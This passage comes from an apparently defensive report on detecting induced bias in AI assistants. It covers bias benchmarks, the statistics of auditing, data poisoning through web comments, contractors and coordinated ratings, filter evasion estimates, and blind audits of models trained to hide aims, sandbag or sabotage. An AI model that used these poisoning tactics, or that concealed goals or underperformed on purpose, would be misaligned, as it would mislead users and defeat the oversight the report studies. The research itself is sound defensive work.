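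In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies used prompts that forced the model to choose one of the four answers. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and most of the invalid answers they examined stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion. The researchers tried several ways of forcing a choice, including telling the model that the user's grandmother would die if it didn't choose, and which ones worked depended on the model.

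Small differences in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. The largest shifts in overall position were greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes.

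They then asked the two models to write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts about each statement. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, and neither switched the other way. Free writing was only slightly more stable, with GPT-3.5 still contradicting itself on 13 statements and Mistral on 10.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire because it allows consistent comparisons on a large scale, though the paper concedes that fixed choices miss much of what a model would write. It cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on several different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own results partly support this, because both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording. However, a model that answered at random would score near the centre,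 and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises the possibility that small models land there because they barely respond to what the statements say.

The instability is less of a problem for detecting an attack, because the tester is comparing two models, and if both receive the same ten wordings, much of the effect of wording cancels. But this doesn't help if the tilt appears only in free writing, which is what most users ask for. Röttger and colleagues recommend using prompts that resemble real use, running many checks with altered wording, and limiting claims to the setting tested. Most of the newer tests follow at least the first of these recommendations.

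### Newer tests and their results

In the main experiments of *IssueBench*, by some of the same researchers, each model answered 1,000 different requests per issue, five times each. The requests were modelled on real ones, and using so many kept any single wording from deciding the result. On more than 70% of the issues, all eight models took the same stance in at least half of their answers, although the prompts asked for none. On 17 of 20 issues with data on American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The models differed most clearly on Chinese politics, which Alibaba's Qwen wrote about more favourably than the others did.

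Companies have also built their own tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The final score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

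OpenAI's older models had bias scores of up to 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias appeared mostly on charged prompts, and most strongly on liberal ones. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so part of a model's score comes from the strict grading.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do. Because the test leaves out web search, it would miss bias that comes from retrieved pages.

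Anthropic gives a model pairs of opposite requests on the same subject, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican policy, and checks whether the model helps equally well with both. The test contains 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

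Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all of these answers, including its own. When Anthropic regraded a sample with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% in a similar exercise with human graders. This agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right, since both models may make the same mistakes. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because only GPT-5 and Gemini ran without system prompts.

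Neither company's headline score shows whether a model leans liberal or conservative. An attacker could therefore turn a mild liberal lean into an equally mild conservative one without changing either score, even though the model's advice would have changed considerably.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can help both sides and still slant its answers. They paired 50 topics, such as socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan, and had a model compare the answers for their use of 38 techniques, including selective caveats and loaded emphasis. They also ran the public version of Anthropic's test. The table gives their results for four models.

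| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts | Consistency of tone and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 looks nearly neutral in the column that mainly reflects whether it gives both sides comparable help, but heavily slanted in the column that reflects how it words that help. In one example, it wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam, and instead offered a narrower criticism of particular laws and movements.

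The percentages aren't directly comparable. Graders gave each pair one of three marks for tone, so 38% doesn't mean that 62% of the pairs were slanted. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, though Phan and colleagues report that other graders ranked the models in the same order.

Human ratings avoid the problem of one model judging another. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 disputed issues. Each participant first gave an opinion on the issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. The researchers define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, and as highly as possible.

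| Source of the answer | Approval from the liberal side | Approval from the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The liberal lean is consistent with an earlier study, described by Harrison (2025), in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. Grok came close to a tie on average only because it leaned left on some issues, such as abortion, and right on others, such as deportation. Approval ratings also don't measure accuracy. One participant disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers because they thought the issue had only one side.

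Other tests published in 2026 go beyond single questions about American politics. One of them, *Poli-Bias*, covers international conflicts. It compares the gap between answers about different countries with the gap in a set of control pairs, which shows how much two answers differ anyway. Two Qwen3.5 models exceeded this baseline the most, partly because they rejected the premise for only one of the countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models.

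*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' votes with those of real parties. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tests models in 20 role-play scenarios in which the pressure to take a side grows over four stages.

Other researchers can easily reuse published prompts, but developers can also train models on them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new prompt pairs in the style of Anthropic's to make a model more even-handed. If a developer trains a model on prompts like those in a test, a good score on that test is weaker evidence that the model will do well on other prompts.

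### How many answers a test needs

A tester can make two mistakes, raising a false alarm about a clean model or missing a real tilt. A common standard accepts a 5% risk of the first (the significance level) and a 20% risk of the second (which gives 80% power). If each answer scores 0 or 1 and the average is near 50%, the number of independent answers needed from each model is about

**n = 7.85 × 2 × 0.25 ÷ d² ≈ 3.925 ÷ d²**

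Here d is the tilt, 0.25 is the variance of a score that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and 7.85 comes from the two accepted risks.

| Clean model | Altered model | Answers needed from each, about |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 390 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,570 |
| 50% | 52.6% | 5,800 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% | 51% | 39,000 |

Halving the tilt quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. The third row uses the 2.6-point tilt from Graf and colleagues, who tested two models on 60 questions. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, a test of that size would reliably detect only tilts of about 26 points or more. Both models answered the same questions, which makes smaller tilts easier to detect.

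Scores far from 50% vary less, so it takes fewer answers to measure them equally precisely. If each of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs were marked only pass or fail, two models near 95% would have to differ by about 2.4 points for the test to separate them reliably. Most of the gaps between the top four models are smaller than that. Anthropic also warns that repeating the test may move the scores beyond the margins of error it reports.

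Grading errors increase the number of answers a tester needs. If a grader mislabels 10% of answers in each direction, a real bias of 2 percentage points appears as 1.6, and the tester needs about 15,300 answers from each model instead of 9,800.

### Why repeated answers count for less

The formula assumes that every answer is independent, but answers to the same question tend to be alike. If a question mentions cheap ink, the model may recommend Epson nearly every time, so asking it again adds little information. The formula for advisers who share errors also corrects for this. Suppose a tester collects 49 answers to each of 200 questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. Each set of 49 is then worth 49 ÷ (1 + 48 × 0.5) = 1.96 independent answers. All 9,800 answers together are worth 392 independent ones, enough to detect a ten-point tilt but far too few to detect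 a two-point one.

This loss is much smaller if both models answer the same questions. The tester can then subtract the clean model's score from the altered model's score on each question, and the effect of cheap ink largely drops out. Two sources of uncertainty remain, the randomness of individual answers and differences in the tilt from one question to the next. For K questions with m answers from each model, the typical error in the average tilt is

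**√[ (v + 2w/m) ÷ K ]**

where v is the variance of the tilt between questions and w is the variance of repeated answers to one question. A correlation of 0.5 makes w about 0.125. If the tilt typically varies by 10 points between questions, v is 0.01. A test can reliably find a tilt about 2.8 times its typical error, which gives the following results.

| Questions | Answers to each, per model | Total answers per model | Smallest tilt the test reliably finds |
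|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 9,800 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.0 points |
| 800 | 12 | 9,600 | 1.7 points |

Asking more questions therefore helps more than repeating the same ones. The variation between questions matters because the tester wants to draw conclusions about printer questions in general. If the tester cared only about those 200 questions, they could ignore that variation, and repeating the questions would keep improving the estimate.

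These tests require a suitable clean model for comparison. If the closest one available is last year's version, they may precisely measure the effects of a legitimate update instead of an attacker's bias.

### Broad biases are easier to find

An attacker who wants to influence many answers can tilt a lot of subjects slightly or a few subjects strongly. A broad tilt gives auditors more chances to notice it, because any question they ask provides some evidence. A narrow one affects a general test only through the few questions that happen to touch it. If b is the breadth and t is the tilt on affected questions, the average tilt is b × t, and a general test needs about

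**3.925 ÷ (b × t)²**

answers from each model. The table applies this to the two shopping models described earlier and to the model that nudges users towards North Korea's view. It treats the answers as independent.

| Bias | Breadth | Tilt where it appears | Answers needed in a general test | Answers needed on the right subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every shopping question | 100% | 2 points | 9,800 | 9,800 |
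| Printers only | 4% | 50 points | 9,800 | Fewer than 20 |
| Korea only | 1% | 20 points | 980,000 | About 100 |

An auditor needs a lot of testing to detect the broad shopping bias, but can look for it by asking about any product. The printer bias has the same average effect, but a reviewer who asked about printers would find it in an afternoon.

An auditor needs far fewer answers when testing each subject separately. Suppose Korea is one of 100 equally sized subjects. At a 5% significance level, about five clean subjects would be flagged by mistake, so the auditor needs stronger evidence for each one. This raises the number of answers needed per subject from about 100 to about 230, or 23,000 in all. That is a fortieth of what a test of the general average would need, but the method works only if Korea is on the list of subjects.

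The main weakness of these tests is the limited range of topics on their lists. The tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Phan and Stray and colleagues all concentrate on American politics, so a model that favored HP printers could pass every one of them. An attacker can also read the published topics and choose a different one. Auditors can respond by keeping some questions private, and some victims have reason to run their own tests. Epson would notice if assistants stopped recommending its printers, and political parties have staff who look for unfair treatment, but a local official or a small firm probably wouldn't think to check.

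Ordinary users are also more likely to notice a bias that affects many answers, as they did with Grok's replies about South Africa, although those replies were far more conspicuous than a two-point preference. An auditor who detects a faint, broad bias may struggle to attribute it to an attack, because developers update their models often and an update alone can move scores by a few points.

Sampling questions from real conversations, as OpenAI did for its 0.01% estimate, reduces the dependence on lists because the sample reflects what people ask. If one answer in 10,000 concerns printers, a sample of a million answers contains about 100 on that topic. Those are enough to reveal a 20-point bias if someone examines them separately, but not a two-point bias.

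## Telling an attack from ordinary bias

A careful test might find that an assistant recommends HP printers five percentage points more often than last year's version did. This would show the direction and size of the shift but not its cause. Someone may have paid contractors to praise HP, or HP may have released a better printer and received more favorable reviews. Most shifts like this probably have an ordinary explanation, so an investigator should look for one before accusing anyone.

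### Where ordinary bias comes from

The text a model learns from is rarely balanced. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six datasets behind the open models OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. The true skew may be slightly larger, because the classification method missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in a test on news articles.

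The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with 239 policy statements from European voting guides. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated strongly (0.88) with the balance of opinion in their training text. This shows that a political lean can match the training data without any sign of an attacker, though it doesn't prove that the text caused the models' positions.

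Raters' preferences can add to a lean during post-training. In the dataset that taught OLMo 3 which replies people prefer, Ceron and colleagues classed 1.88% of documents as left-leaning and 0.42% as right-leaning. These figures are only indirect evidence about raters, because they describe the documents' content, not which replies the raters chose. *Hidden Persuaders* found that models favoured Joe Biden more strongly after post-training, but post-training also includes training on example answers, so raters may explain only part of that difference.

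Assistants also tend to agree with the person asking. In ISD's audit, chatbots cited Kremlin-attributed sources roughly twice as often when a question invited a pro-Russian view as when it was neutral. A tester can expose this bias by asking the same question from both sides, because it changes direction with the user, while an attacker's global bias should push the same way whoever asks.

Finally, developers deliberately add or reduce bias in answers. Stray and colleagues nearly eliminated a 12-point gap between liberals' and conservatives' approval of GPT 5.4's answers with a single instruction to give each side a paragraph. If a developer adopted that instruction, the assistant's answers would suddenly shift politically, which might look suspicious to anyone who didn't know why.

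### Signs of an attacker

A sudden change between versions shows roughly when a bias arrived. This is most useful when the developer can undo parts of an update separately. For example, running the old weights with the new system prompt, and the new weights with the old prompt, shows whether the weights or the prompt causes the bias. But a new release usually changes many things at once, and legitimate updates change scores too, as GPT-5 did on OpenAI's test for political bias. An attacker who adds a little text to the web every year might also cause no sudden change.

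When a model favours one party but not its close equivalents, the bias is harder to explain as a general lean. Lamerton and Roger tested this on a model they had trained to favour one politician. They questioned it about that politician under the conditions that triggered the loyalty, then substituted four others. The loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of answers for the chosen politician and in 4% to 8% for the others.

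That contrast depends on how carefully the attacker trains the model. The researchers had included examples that taught the model not to help other politicians. Without those examples, the loyal behaviour appeared in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly ones from a similar political group. A carelessly planted loyalty could therefore be mistaken for ordinary sympathy with a party. Ordinary behaviour could also be mistaken for an attack, because one brand may deserve more recommendations than its nearest rival. In one of the researchers' automated audits, the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of 20 runs, even though it had not been altered.

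Comparing a model with others trained on different data can rule out some innocent causes of bias. Ceron and colleagues chose three model families whose training data did not overlap, and the data for all three leaned left. A mild left lean shared by several companies' assistants can therefore be explained without an attacker. A tilt in only one company's assistant is more suspicious, although differences in data and design could also cause it. The comparison fails if several developers trained on the attacker's web pages, because their models may then share the planted bias.

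Suspicious text in the training set gives investigators more concrete evidence. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones at three rates. They had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random samples from each mixture were, then checked the samples with the highest rating.

| Poison rate | Samples with the highest rating | Poisoned | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
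| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The number of false alarms stayed the same while the poison became rarer. Suppose the monitor always caught 40% of the poison, as it did at the highest rate, and wrongly flagged 2% of everything else. At a poison rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the flagged text would be poisoned:

**0.001 × 0.40 ÷ (0.001 × 0.40 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.02**

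These counts are too small to give more than a rough estimate. The poisoned conversations also encouraged extreme acts, which a monitor can recognise easily, whereas a forum post that praises a printer would not look concerning.

Finding such text doesn't prove that it caused the bias, since the model may have learned little from it. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the text. A developer can afford to repeat training on a batch of example answers, but rarely a whole pretraining run. A cheaper substitute is to train a smaller model on the suspicious text, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

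A company's change records may show who edited a prompt, approved a dataset or loaded a file, and whether that person had permission. They contain little about outsiders, such as people who plant web pages. An insider with enough access might also alter the records, and the public normally sees only the company's summary, as with xAI's account of the edit to Grok's prompt.

### An invented case

Suppose the newest version of an assistant recommends Pellam, a hypothetical printer maker, in 34% of its answers to 800 shopping questions, up from 28% for the previous version. With this many questions and several answers to each, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

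The company that makes the assistant turns off web search and tries each version's weights with each version's system prompt. The new weights recommend Pellam 34% of the time with either prompt, and the old weights 28%. The tilt must therefore be in the new weights.

Pellam released a well-reviewed printer in the spring, which could be an innocent reason for the rise. But the assistant's new version also recommends Pellam more often to people who want a second-hand printer at least five years old. Orrin, a rival with similar prices and reviews, has not gained. The rate at which other companies' assistants recommend Pellam rose by only one point, though they were trained on web text from the same months, so better reviews probably account for about one of the six points.

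An outside tester would have to stop there, but the company can search the data it has added since the previous version. It finds 60 example answers that recommend Pellam to people who had asked about something else, such as how to arrange a home office. When it repeats post-training without these answers, the rate falls to 29%. This is strong evidence that the answers caused about five of the six points.

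According to the company's records, one contractor wrote 57 of the 60 answers within two weeks. The contractor may have taken money from Pellam, or may own a Pellam printer and have kept using it as a handy example. An invoice from Pellam's marketing agency would settle the matter. Without such evidence, the company knows what caused the bias and who wrote the answers, but not whether it was an attack.

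### What a positive test is worth

Each clue in the Pellam case could also have an innocent cause, and innocent causes are probably far more common than attacks. Suppose that 1% of flagged tilts come from attacks, and that a test catches 80% of attacks but wrongly flags 10% of ordinary biases. In 10,000 flagged tilts, there are 100 attacks, and the test catches 80 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 ordinary biases. The chance that a positive result means an attack is

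**80 ÷ (80 + 990) ≈ 7.5%**

More than nine in ten accusations based on this test alone would be wrong. A negative result is more informative because it lowers the chance of an attack from 1% to about 0.2%.

All three inputs are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the first. If 10% of flagged tilts came from attacks, 47% of positive results would be attacks. An investigator might reasonably assume a higher percentage for tilts that favour a government known to run propaganda campaigns than for tilts that favour a brand of household appliance.

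Several tests together can be strong evidence of an attack if their mistakes are independent. If the chance of an attack starts at 1% and one positive result raises it to 7.5%, a second positive result from an equally good test would raise it to 39%, and a third would raise it to 84%. But different tests can make the same mistake. For example, Pellam's new printer could explain both the jump between versions and the lead over Orrin. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the ordinary biases that had fooled the first, two positive results would raise the chance to only about 11%. The question about old printers helps because the spring release can't easily explain the answer.

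### Blind audits for hidden aims

Researchers measure how well such investigations work with blind audits. One team alters a model, and another tries to find what is wrong without being told what changed. Most of these audits involve hidden aims or behaviours other than a slight bias, but the auditors still have to trace odd answers to a deliberate change.

In 2025, Marks and others gave four teams a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored in training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams discovered this aim. The exercise is hard to repeat with people, because anyone who has taken part already knows the model's aim.

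Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of the exercise with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong explanation. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Success depended heavily on being able to search the model's training data and use interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's activations. In one run, these tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed by asking questions. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same exercise, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

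Sheshadri and colleagues found less benefit from access to a model's internals. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a helper model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped with some models, but with the rest they were no better than chat or slightly worse. None of the tools they describe searched the training data, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's finding that searching it is valuable.

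One hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI, which appeared only when users discussed specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the slant in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with an interpretability tool and 15 with the varied openings. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into a model, with an average across all the tools of 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

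The test conditions favoured the auditors. Each agent could make ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as success. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, and the agents knew there was one to find. The experiment therefore shows how often auditors miss a planted behaviour, but not how often they would report one in a model that had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of five models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Two of the models deliberately did badly on some tests, while the other three had harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives. After 160 hours of combined work, the auditors had correctly identified one of the underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

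When the auditors could then train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single worked example restored an underperforming model's full ability, but similar training also improved some of the innocent models. The audit covered too few models to give a reliable false-alarm rate, but it shows that the 10% rate in the base-rate example may be too low when an attacker tries to confuse the auditors.

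A more successful audit suggests why people still need to read individual answers. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent collected about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. On its own, the agent identified only one saboteur. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost in the agent's summaries and average scores because all five models behaved oddly in many other ways.

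The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, which made them easier to find. But the harmless models used as the baseline misbehaved more than Anthropic's released version. Treutlein and colleagues say that all three saboteurs would have been easy to find if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version.

Lamerton and Roger's models were much harder to expose by questioning. The five fixed methods of questioning failed unless the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, even when they knew what triggered the loyalty. When they knew the name, the best method exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model. Auditors looking for a global bias don't have to guess any special conditions, but they still need to ask about the right subject.

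### Whose influence counts as an attack

People may agree on what caused a bias and still disagree about whether to call it an attack, especially when the cause is material that governments publish. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that Waight and colleagues suspect the slant they found came from how models are trained, not from a direct effort at manipulation, but warn that states could exploit the same process. He also quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, who writes that state-backed outlets often aim mainly to infect AI models with false claims.

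Publishers may differ in whether they intend to influence models. Chinese newspapers print party scripts to persuade their readers, whereas the Pravda network seems to publish for web crawlers. If an attack requires intent to change a model, the newspapers' articles are not an attack. This definition also avoids counting ordinary writers as attackers, since anyone who argues a case online may slightly influence the next model. But outsiders can rarely prove intent, and a government that wanted to influence models could say it was writing for its citizens.

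A rule based on effects would avoid that problem by treating any organised campaign that biases a model as an attack, whatever its purpose. But the rule would also cover charities, churches and fan clubs that publish a lot, so it seems too broad.

Deception is a better test than intention for telling an attack from ordinary marketing, because many companies now openly write for chatbots. A company that publishes accurate specifications for chatbots to read deceives nobody. A company that posts fake customer reviews, or bribes a contractor who writes example answers, misleads the developer and its users about where the praise came from.

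An owner who builds a conservative or socialist outlook into an assistant and calls it impartial deceives its users, even if this breaks no rule inside the company. Announcing the outlook would avoid the deception. Some people would reserve the word "attack" for outsiders and disobedient employees and call the owner's concealment misconduct or false advertising, but users would receive the same answers under either label.

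### Whether a neutral baseline exists

Detecting an outsider's attack requires comparing the model with a clean version that the attacker hasn't altered. The clean version can have biases of its own, because only the change from it matters. If the suspected attacker is the model's owner, there may never have been a version without the owner's preferences, in which case critics have to compare the model with an ideal of neutrality.

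There are several conflicting ideals for an unbiased model. Stray and colleagues look for answers that both sides approve of equally. A model that reflected the balance of opinion in its training text would lean left, if Ceron and colleagues' counts are right. A model that followed expert opinion would please one side more whenever the experts agreed with that side. Ceron and colleagues write about models' "stances" instead of their bias, partly because people often take bias to mean something that needs correcting.

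In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that requires United States agencies to buy only language models developed to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them. The order does not apply to the assistants that companies sell to the public.

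This wording would forbid a slant only if the owner chose it and kept it secret. A developer whose model had absorbed state propaganda or poisoned web pages would not break this rule, because the developer did not intend the result. The order also has a more general rule that models must not manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and it is less clear how that applies to an accident.

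The main dispute is about what the order treats as ideology. The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), in which it includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many people consider those concepts legitimate subjects of research. The order's examples of biased models include one that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, which a supporter of the order could call an error by anyone's standard. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

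Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asks what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. Experts interviewed for Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) questioned how the government would carry out the policy and how it might affect free speech. A developer that discovers a left lean in its training text can leave it alone or add conservative examples to correct it, and an opponent could call either decision a political judgment.

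The government's later guidance is worded more neutrally. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), repeats the neutrality rule without mentioning DEI. It requires agencies to ask sellers for basic documents, such as a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and for a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, bias test results, training done abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applies the policy to the department's purchases.

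These documents could help an agency notice an openly chosen slant or a change by a reseller, but they are less useful for detecting a slant that the seller hides. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible, and Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An owner that had secretly slanted its model would choose the tests and report the results.

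## Preventing and repairing an induced bias

A developer can try to stop an attacker at every point where text or instructions reach the model. The early defences filter trillions of tokens written by strangers, and the later ones protect a few files that only employees should be able to change. Researchers have tested few of these defences against a planted preference, so much of the case for them is inferred from how the attacks work.

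### Web text

Graf and colleagues suggest that the software that reduces web pages to plain text could recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately. Only 3.4% of the pages they examined had a comment section, so dropping comments would leave most of the crawl unchanged. The developer would lose some useful text, such as a programmer's correction under a tutorial. This defence does not protect against sites the attacker owns, and it is hard to apply to forums, where visitors write almost everything.

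A milder measure is to trace where text came from and give less weight to pages where anyone can post. About 23% of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account, so this would affect roughly 0.8% of the crawl (3.4% × 23%). It would also penalise the articles on those pages, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who registers accounts on other sites.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and collection time of every document, along with any later changes to it. These records help a developer who discovers one planted page to find others from the same site, though they don't keep planted pages out. They are less useful when other sites have copied the text, as happened with most of the Chinese state text.

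Developers can also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. The same method would work well against brief edits to Wikipedia. If a developer used only sentences that appeared in two successive snapshots, a false sentence that an editor removed within an hour would almost never be included, unless the attacker restored it in time for the second snapshot. However, this method makes the training text older, and a planted comment that nobody deletes will eventually be included.

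Graf and colleagues propose these changes to text processing but do not test them. They also suggest that website owners require accounts, look for repetitive comments and limit how fast people can post. A few platforms, including WordPress, run many of the web's comment sections, so better default settings there could protect a lot of sites at once.

### What filters catch and what they cost

Ordinary quality filters stop some poisoned text. *Winter Soldier* (2025), a study of text planted in pretraining data, reports that an off-the-shelf filter rated all the planted text low quality, but the study made no attempt to disguise that text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, planted comments passed filtering almost as often as real ones.

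Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to argue that even an extremely accurate filter may not be enough. They put the poison needed for a backdoor at about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, that is still a tiny share:

**287 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.0003%**

But a thousandfold increase would defeat some attackers. If each comment has about 50 tokens and a 0.13% chance of getting through the earlier processing, an attacker relying on comments would have to post on about 4.4 billion pages, more than twice as many as a monthly Common Crawl contains. A publisher with its own sites would find it much easier. The Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, would need only about 80 tokens in each if all the articles reached the filter. These figures apply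 to a backdoor with a rare trigger, not to a planted opinion.

The calculation also assumes that the filter never discards clean text. If it discarded 1% of that text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens to remove fewer than 300 million. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for data that combines text with other media, warns that filtering can remove more honest examples from some sources than from others. A filter that treated praise for a company as suspicious could discard genuine reviews of a good printer and accidentally bias the model against it.

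A filter works better if attackers can't study it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping its details secret and dividing the work among several teams, although they acknowledge this slows development and may make the filter worse. They also suggest occasionally adding known poison to the data. If the filter lets it through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

### Screening example answers

Post-training data is small enough to check more carefully. Banerjee and Aarne recommend scrutinizing examples bought from outside companies more closely and recording which model wrote each machine-generated example. They also want more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, which would make it harder for a single employee to poison it unnoticed.

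The evidence on automated screening is mixed. Lamerton and Roger found that a monitoring model could pick out poisoned examples even when they were rare, but that questioning the finished model mostly failed to reveal its secret loyalty. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a planted sentiment could survive data filtering, even when the filter was set up to look for it. Screening is worth doing, but a clean result doesn't prove the data is safe. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining screening with records of where the data came from and audits of the trained model.

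Counting how often each contractor's examples mention a company could catch a careless attacker. If one contractor's examples mention a printer company 20 times as often as everyone else's, a reviewer can check those examples instead of the whole dataset. The count would miss an attacker who spread the work among many contractors or avoided naming the company.

### Limiting the influence of ratings

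A developer that trains on users' reactions has to decide how much weight to give each person's reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "love" reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. A reward model predicts how people will rate a reply and is used to score new replies during post-training. Users gave this reaction to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers raised its share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. This gave each reaction about a hundred times as much weight, relative to a message without one, as it had in the original data. The same adjustment would also amplify the reactions of a small group of coordinated users.

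The researchers combined this score with one based on expert raters' preferences and another for safety. The other two scores could limit the influence of users who reward harmful or unhelpful answers, but answers that slightly favor HP might score well on all three.

Limiting the number of ratings from each account would make an attack take more work. Hostile ratings can work even when honest ones greatly outnumber them, so an absolute limit is probably safer than a limit on each user's share of the ratings. If each account could contribute five ratings, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit 100. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a limit, and a determined attacker could create the accounts. The developer could ignore ratings from new accounts, but would then learn less from new users.

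The developer could also discard ratings of replies whose wording the user had dictated. This would exclude ratings from the prompts Hillel and colleagues used, and would lose little other feedback because few people rate such replies for ordinary reasons.

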